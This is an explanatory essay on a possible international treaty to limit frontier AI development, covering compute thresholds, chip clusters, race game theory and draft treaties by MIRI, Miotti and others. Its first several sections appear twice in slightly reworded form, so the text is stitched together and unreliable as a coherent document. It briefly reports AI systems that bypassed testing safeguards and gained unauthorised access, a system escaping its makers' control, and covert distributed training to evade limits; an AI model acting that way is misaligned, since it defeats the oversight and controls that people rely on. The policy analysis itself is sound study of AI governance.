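# A Global Agreement to Monitor and Control AI Development, and Who Is Consulted in Drafting It

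## What a global agreement on AI development means

A global agreement on AI development would be a treaty under which states limit the most dangerous AI work and let others check that they comply. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI. Researchers have written drafts of such a treaty, and governments have begun to discuss parts of one. In late 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

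### The technology an agreement would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. This group changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it, so a treaty that listed models by name would soon be out of date. Drafters instead look for quantities that an inspector could measure.

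The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and each adjustment takes operations. More operations have tended to produce more capable models. In the *Summary* of its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to prohibit superhuman AI, cites an estimate that about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, the first being GPT-4. Compute is only a proxy for capability, because better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer operations.

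AI chips are the specialised processors that carry out these operations. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit of comparison, and MIRI puts it at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Many proposals target the hardware because anyone can copy software in seconds.

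A data centre is a building that supplies thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections, so that they can work together on one training run. Developers need data centres because a large run would take too long on fewer chips. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take one chip some 800 years. The same run would take about 50 years on sixteen chips, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, and about a month on ten thousand.

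### Treaties, declarations, understandings and pledges

States and companies have already signed many documents about AI. These documents differ in whom they bind and how strictly.

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong against the others. A treaty can be legally binding and still require very little. The AI example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described the groundwork for it as preparation for the first legally binding AI treaty. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

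A political declaration records what governments say they want but creates no legal duties. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued one on frontier AI, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Among other things, they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

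A bilateral understanding is looser still, and may exist only in what two governments tell each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is VOA's term for AI). Without one, other governments have no text to hold either president to.

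Companies can also make their own promises. The White House and several leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but lists questions it leaves open. A company cannot become party to a treaty between states, so treaty limits would apply to it once its government had written them into national statutes or licences.

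Lawyers call binding texts such as treaties and statutes hard law, and non-binding texts soft law. Soft law can come first and become binding later. MIRI sketches such a route for the United States and China. The two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI in attacks on critical infrastructure, then give advance notice of large training runs, then accept verifiable limits, and finally sign a treaty that others join.

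### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

Treaty-making starts with a mandate, a decision by states to negotiate on a stated subject. This stage alone can take years. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that a UN human-rights investigator raised the problem of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, in 2013. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to decide the next step. Nearly 100 wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention that hosts the talks requires every member to agree, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The meeting agreed to two more years of work to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N.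 talks on AI killer robots* (2026). It is still undecided whether that accord would be legally binding.

Once they have a mandate, delegations draft the text, often in closed meetings. The states then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about treaties, adoption requires the agreement of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, two thirds of those voting, unless the states choose another rule. Adoption alone does not oblige anyone to obey the limits.

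States next sign the treaty. For most large treaties, signing signals an intention to join and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved. Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone, however many states have signed it, because its text sets a condition for entry into force, such as a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by particular states.

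### The race argument

The first argument for a global agreement is that AI can cause harm across borders. An AI system trained in one country can break into computers in another. The leaders who signed the September call pointed to recent systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Developers also operate across borders, and Tallberg and colleagues warn of a regulatory race to the bottom if looser rules give a state a competitive edge.

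AI companies may also be afraid to slow down alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the leaders of several rival American companies backed him. Each of them may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Governments have the same worry about each other.

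Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled that worry as a game between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, c, because of the added danger. The table below puts invented numbers into their formulas: A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1. The first figure in each cell is Country 1's expected payoff, and the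 second is Country 2's.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 gets 6 by being careful too and 7 by racing. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 3 by being careful and 5 by racing. Country 1 does better by racing in both cases, and the same holds for Country 2, so both race and each gets 5 when it could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A mere promise to be careful would not last, since each side gains by breaking it. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making a breach easy to detect and penalizing it heavily.

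Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does only if (½ − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing against a careful rival, exceeds c, the shared cost. With the numbers above it does, since the gain is 2 and the cost is 1. If c rises to 4 and nothing else changes, two careful countries still get 6 each, but racing against a careful rival brings only 4, so neither gains by racing first. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, because it gets 2 that way and 0 by staying careful. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, and the obstacle to cooperation in it is mistrust.

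So the table misdescribes the case if a state expects racing to do it enough harm. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a rule for how much harm is enough when the choice is between building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and not building it. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(k + 1). For a government that thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. One reader objected below the post that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning much more than this assumes. The objection is fair, and it shows how much the threshold depends on what particular people in power believe.

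*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe must look before a state prefers to pause, assuming that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing one. With two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and fairly clear knowledge of who would win, racing is the only stable outcome in the model if a state thinks the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual pause is stable if the two states trust each other, and above that each would pause whatever the other did. When one state is well ahead, the leader may want to pause while the laggard sees a chance to catch up. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. I would put more weight on the general pattern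 than on the thresholds.

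## What a global agreement on AI development means

A global agreement on AI development would be a treaty under which states limit the most dangerous work on artificial intelligence and let others check their compliance. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, though researchers have drafted such treaties and governments have begun to discuss parts of one. Late in 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

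### The technology an agreement would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it. A treaty that listed models by name would soon be out of date, so drafters look for quantities that an inspector could measure.

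The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. During training, developers run large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, and each adjustment takes operations. Models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. The *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to prohibit superhuman AI, cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Compute is only a proxy for capability, because better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer operations.

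AI chips are the specialised processors that carry out these operations. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit of comparison, and MIRI puts its capacity at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware. Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. MIRI's draft focuses on hardware because anyone can copy software in seconds.

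A data centre is a building that supplies thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections so that they can work together on one training run. Developers need them because large runs would take too long on a few chips. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take one chip about 800 years. It would take about 50 years on sixteen chips, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, and about a month on ten thousand.

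### Treaties, declarations, understandings and pledges

States and companies have already signed many documents about AI, which differ in whom they bind and how strictly.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it under international law, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong against the other parties. A binding treaty can still require very little. The AI example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described the groundwork for it as preparation for the first legally binding AI treaty. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

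A political declaration records what governments say they want but creates no legal duties. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued one on frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Among other things, they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

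A bilateral understanding is looser still, and may exist only in what two governments tell each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is VOA's term for AI). Other governments therefore have no text with which to hold either president to it.

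Companies can also make promises. The White House and several leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. A company cannot become party to a treaty between states, so treaty limits would reach it through national law, once its government had written them into statutes or licences.

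Lawyers call binding texts such as treaties and statutes hard law, and non-binding texts soft law. Soft law can later become hard law. MIRI outlines such a route for the United States and China, starting with a joint promise not to use AI in attacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of large training runs, then verifiable limits, and finally a treaty that other countries join.

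### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

A treaty starts with a mandate, which is a decision by states to negotiate on a stated subject. Getting one can take years. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls that a UN human-rights investigator raised the problem of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, in 2013. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Nearly 100 wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention that hosts the talks requires every member to agree, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The countries agreed to work for two more years to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations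 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). It is still undecided whether that accord would be binding.

Once delegations have a mandate, they draft the text, often in closed meetings. The states then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adoption requires the agreement of all the states that drew up the text, or two thirds of those voting at an international conference, unless the states choose another rule. Adoption alone does not oblige any state to obey the limits.

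States then sign the treaty. For most large treaties, a state signs to show that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. It commits to the treaty's duties when it ratifies, usually after its parliament approves. Even then, a treaty with a hundred signatures may not be in force, because it may not have met the conditions set in its text, such as a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by particular states.

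### The race argument

The first argument for a global agreement is that AI can cause harm across borders. An AI system trained in one country can break into computers in another. The leaders who signed the September call pointed to recent AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Developers also operate across borders, and Tallberg and colleagues warn of a regulatory race to the bottom if looser rules give a state a competitive edge.

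AI companies also fear slowing down alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the leaders of several rival American companies backed him. Each of them may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Governments have the same worry about each other.

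*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models that worry as a game between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The table below applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers: A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1. The first figure in each cell is Country 1's expected payoff, and the second is Country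 2's.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 gets a payoff of 6 by being careful too and 7 by racing. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 3 by being careful and 5 by racing. Country 1 does better by racing either way, and the same holds for Country 2, so both race and get 5 when they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful would not last on its own, since each side gains by breaking it. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making a breach easy to detect and harmful to the country that commits it.

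The result depends on c, the shared cost. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does only if (½ − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing against a careful rival, exceeds c. With the numbers above, it does, by 2 to 1. If c rises to 4 and the other numbers stay the same, two careful countries still get 6 each, but racing against a careful rival brings only 4, so neither gains by racing if it expects the other to be careful. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, which brings 2, than by staying careful, which brings 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, in which mistrust is the obstacle to cooperation.

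So the table does not fit a state that expects racing to do it enough harm. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple rule for how much harm is enough when the choice is between building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and not building it. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom passes 1/(k + 1). For a government that thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. One reader objected in a comment that a leader who expects superintelligence to conquer ageing might value winning far more highly. The objection is fair, and it means the threshold depends on what the particular people in power believe.

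Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and ask how bad a state must think the catastrophe would be before it prefers to pause. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome if both states think the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, a mutual pause is stable if the states trust each other, and above that each would pause whatever the other did. The order of these outcomes is a more reliable finding than the thresholds, which change with every assumption. When one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the other sees a chance to overtake. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of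 its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the premise behind the race to superintelligence, that it would bring decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and a system that escaped control would have the same advantage over its makers. This argument doesn't apply if the premise is false, but neither does the main reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American attempt to get there first could start the race it was meant to win.

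AI development also goes on for years, so a model in which each side chooses once, at the same time, describes it poorly. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race when the risk is low and show restraint when it is high, while at intermediate risk either outcome can hold. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies, and only suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China.

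### The case against

An agreement would have an economic cost even if everyone obeyed it. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and VOA reported that Trump has vowed to block rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". The amount of that value the world would forgo depends on which AI development the agreement restricts.

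Other critics fear the power of the international body that would enforce the agreement, since it could halt a training run in any country. Some expect it to intervene mainly to protect the companies already in the lead. Katzke and Futerman see the same danger of concentrated power in a race to build superintelligence, because whoever controlled it would gain unprecedented power in their own country. This dispute is about who would run the international body and who could overrule it.

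The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote. The warning was about one country stopping alone. An agreement that binds both sides addresses this concern only if each can verify that the other isn't cheating.

### Content, consent and consultation

Disputes about an agreement often confuse three questions: what it should contain, which states must accept it, and whom the negotiators should hear. The Geneva weapons talks show the difference. Most of the states there wanted binding rules, but the talks lacked the necessary consent because a few military powers could block the outcome. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots pressed their views in public, but only states could decide.

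More consultation would not have supplied the missing consent, and even unanimous consent would not have shown that anyone had asked the people the rules affect. The payoff table includes only two states, leaving out all the others, the companies that build the systems, and the people affected. Many of the omitted governments see different dangers from those behind the race argument. A main theme of Goldberg's interview with Dwan is how differently the Global South and the few leading AI powers perceive the risks.

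## Which AI development the agreement would restrict

An agreement could halt frontier AI development, cap it or license it. A halt forbids work that would make frontier models more capable. A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, but lets developers keep improving models trained below it. A licence system sets no size limit, but developers need permission for large runs and lose it if the model looks dangerous.

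Negotiators also have to decide what triggers the restriction. It could be an amount of training compute, the size of a chip cluster, a capability that testers measure in a model, or a kind of research. Most drafts start with compute.

### A halt, a cap and a licence

MIRI's draft treaty proposes a halt to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the treaty's full text with notes. The drafters think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Existing models could stay in use, though the drafters concede that the world would forgo some useful AI in the meantime.

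The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. No new model may take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers may use at most 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that predates the agreement. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are not overseen. Supervisors may grant exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for training above the limits.

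These limits would have prevented the training of some models that already existed when MIRI published the limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

The ban at 10²⁴ has a precedent in a treaty that Andrea Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same figure but forbids states to possess or use larger models as well as to build them, so it would ban GPT-4. It also bans human-level AI regardless of compute, but it has no equivalent of MIRI's limits on research into better algorithms.

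*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes licensed development instead. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would choose a compute threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. A developer that kept passing these checks could train a model of any size.

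| | MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty | Scholefield and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Halt | Cap | Licence |
| Supervision starts at | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | A threshold chosen by safety institutes |
| Ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of old models) | 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed level |
| Limits on algorithm research | Yes | No | No |

The categories overlap, because both MIRI and Miotti would license the runs in their middle bands. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else may build. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory.

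### Training compute

Under the MIRI draft, a developer must submit an estimate of a run's training compute before it starts, along with all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Take sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation, for 30 days:

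16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

This cluster would take 18 days to reach the point where MIRI's supervision starts, six months to reach 10²³ FLOP, and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the same number of chips would reach the ban in two years, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Even under the assumptions behind the five-year estimate, a developer with a thousand chips could reach the ban in a month.

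The precision of the arithmetic also affects the count. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that the 16-bit and 8-bit operations common in AI training don't count. The MIRI draft closes that loophole by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A larger problem is that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Lawmakers have mostly set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold for their ban because they think setting it too high would be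 far worse than setting it too low.

Developers can also make a model more capable with little extra training. One way is to let it compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI's o-series models do. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. The MIRI draft would leave many large models available for distillation, since it lets people keep using models far above the threshold of its own ban.

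### Chip clusters

A cluster limit applies to the hardware before any training begins. Inspectors measure the combined speed of the linked chips. Under the MIRI draft, every cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared. The owner can keep the chips but must accept monitoring, and may have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

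Scher and colleagues set the limit at sixteen chips partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all individuals can afford. They also wanted an undeclared cluster to be too slow for a banned training run. They consider data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easy to find but expect the search to become difficult below 100, so a limit of sixteen is already ambitious.

Someone could try to evade the ban by splitting up the hardware. Sixty clusters of sixteen chips, each in a different city, have nearly the capacity of the thousand chips that could reach the ban's threshold in a month, though slow connections between them would waste some of it. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together over a network. The rule therefore covers the sixty clusters, but inspectors would have to discover that they were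 working together. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discussed covert training of this kind in an April 2026 post.

The limit also covers some military and intelligence data centres even though they do no AI work, and their owners may not want foreign inspectors near them. Scher and colleagues suggest less intrusive checks for such sites, but admit that other parties might find this unfair.

### Measured capability

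Drafters, including Scher and colleagues, would rather restrict what a model can do than how much computation ("compute") is used to train it. Scher and colleagues use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testers can find a dangerous ability only once the model exists. The agreement would then have to control how people use that model as well as how they train its successors.

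Testers measure a model's capabilities through evaluations, such as asking it to break into a computer system or answer questions about making weapons. Developers know their models best but have an interest in favourable results. Private auditors are more independent. Scholefield and colleagues want public institutes to handle the tests that need access to a model's inner workings or to classified information.

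Test results can understate or overstate a model's danger. Small changes to the wording of a task can change the score considerably, and nobody can list every harmful ability in advance. A model that scores well on biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Righetti for tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before going further.

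Under either approach, someone must judge ambiguous evidence while a developer waits to continue an expensive run. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues therefore use compute to decide which models to scrutinize and evaluations to decide whether development may continue. This uses each measure where it works best, but it still depends on tests good enough to justify a pause.

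### Kinds of research

Limits on research are based on the purpose of the work. The MIRI draft restricts four kinds: methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers or evading the compute limits, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. An international office would classify each restricted project as either banned or controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing the work. Researchers could continue to work on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis.

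The drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to restrict AI research because developers can improve a model with better algorithms as well as with more compute, and if only one were limited, they could still use the other.

The line would be hard to apply. A chemist who finds a way to train a drug-discovery model with a tenth of the compute may have found a way to do the same for a chatbot. Under the draft, officials would have to judge whether work "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which means predicting the results of unfinished research. New approaches to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

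Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has no link to the government. Courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule violates free speech. AI algorithms would be harder to contain than bomb designs because companies and universities around the world already know how to work on them.

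### How better algorithms erode a cap

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which MIRI cites as a precedent, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion is as big now as it was in 1974, but the model that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run can produce improves every year as researchers improve their algorithms and data.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C allows capabilities that originally required C × gᵗ. The table applies this to MIRI's ban over two years. Its last two columns divide the draft's limits by g² to give the lower limits needed to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

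| Yearly gain, g | The 10²⁴ ban now permits what once took | Ban needed to offset the gain | Cluster limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 0.44 H100 |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.06 H100 |

Even at the lowest rate, a developer could legally train a model to match one that once took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. At the highest rate, the sixteen-chip cluster could train a model to match DeepSeek-R1 in a month.

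The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. The rate covers 2012 to 2023 and applies only to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It excludes later refinements, such as training models to reason step by step.

The rate of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They compared large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability when the training recipe stays the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. The first two families gave rates of about 5 and 4, and the third gave 20. With uncertainty included, the estimates run from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

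The rate of 16 is the low end of the range in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least compute, and it includes later stages of training. A high rate supports MIRI's case for limiting research, so the figure deserves some caution. But Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the estimate of 6, agreed in a discussion that 3 is too low.

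Epoch AI's essay finds published estimates of the rate ranging from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate lies between 2 and 50. He warns that one of his earlier papers may have overstated it as much as ninefold. Some models may also score well because developers trained them for the tests. None of the three rates is certain enough to write into a treaty, but at most plausible rates a fixed cap would become much weaker within a few years.

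A cap would still slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in compute, which a cap would cut to threefold.

A compute cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest efficiency gains depend on scale. Ten years of progress may have made runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and test the most important advances. If these patterns continue, small runs will improve more slowly than the table implies,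 and researchers under a cap will find fewer breakthroughs. However, the scale result comes from small experiments, which the researchers extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude.

Automated research could instead push the rate up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which then does the next round of research. If that loop can accelerate on existing hardware, a cap on new training runs won't stop it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to start such a loop by themselves. When they republished the proposal in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), they still called it technically sufficient "if implemented today" but warned that further advances could weaken it.

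### What lower thresholds would cost

Most drafters expect to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest one every couple of months. If g were 16, the cap would loosen sixteenfold between annual reviews, but only about 1.6 times between reviews held every two months. Whoever adjusts the thresholds would need a good estimate of g, which does not yet exist.

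Each cut to the threshold would extend the agreement to people it doesn't now cover. At g = 3, keeping pace for two years would require lowering the supervision threshold from 10²² to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A university laboratory with sixteen H100s passes that level in two days. For a run of that size, its researchers would have to hand over their code and data, wait for inspectors from two governments, and use only techniques on an approved list. To try a new training method, they would have to keep the experiment very small or get the method onto the list first.

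The cluster limit would eventually reach home computers if it were lowered in step with algorithmic progress. By MIRI's comparison with consumer hardware, the limit of sixteen H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. It would fall to a single home computer in about three and a half to five years at g = 3, and in less than two years at g = 16. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that inspectors must either monitor a growing share of the world's hardware or start with a large share.

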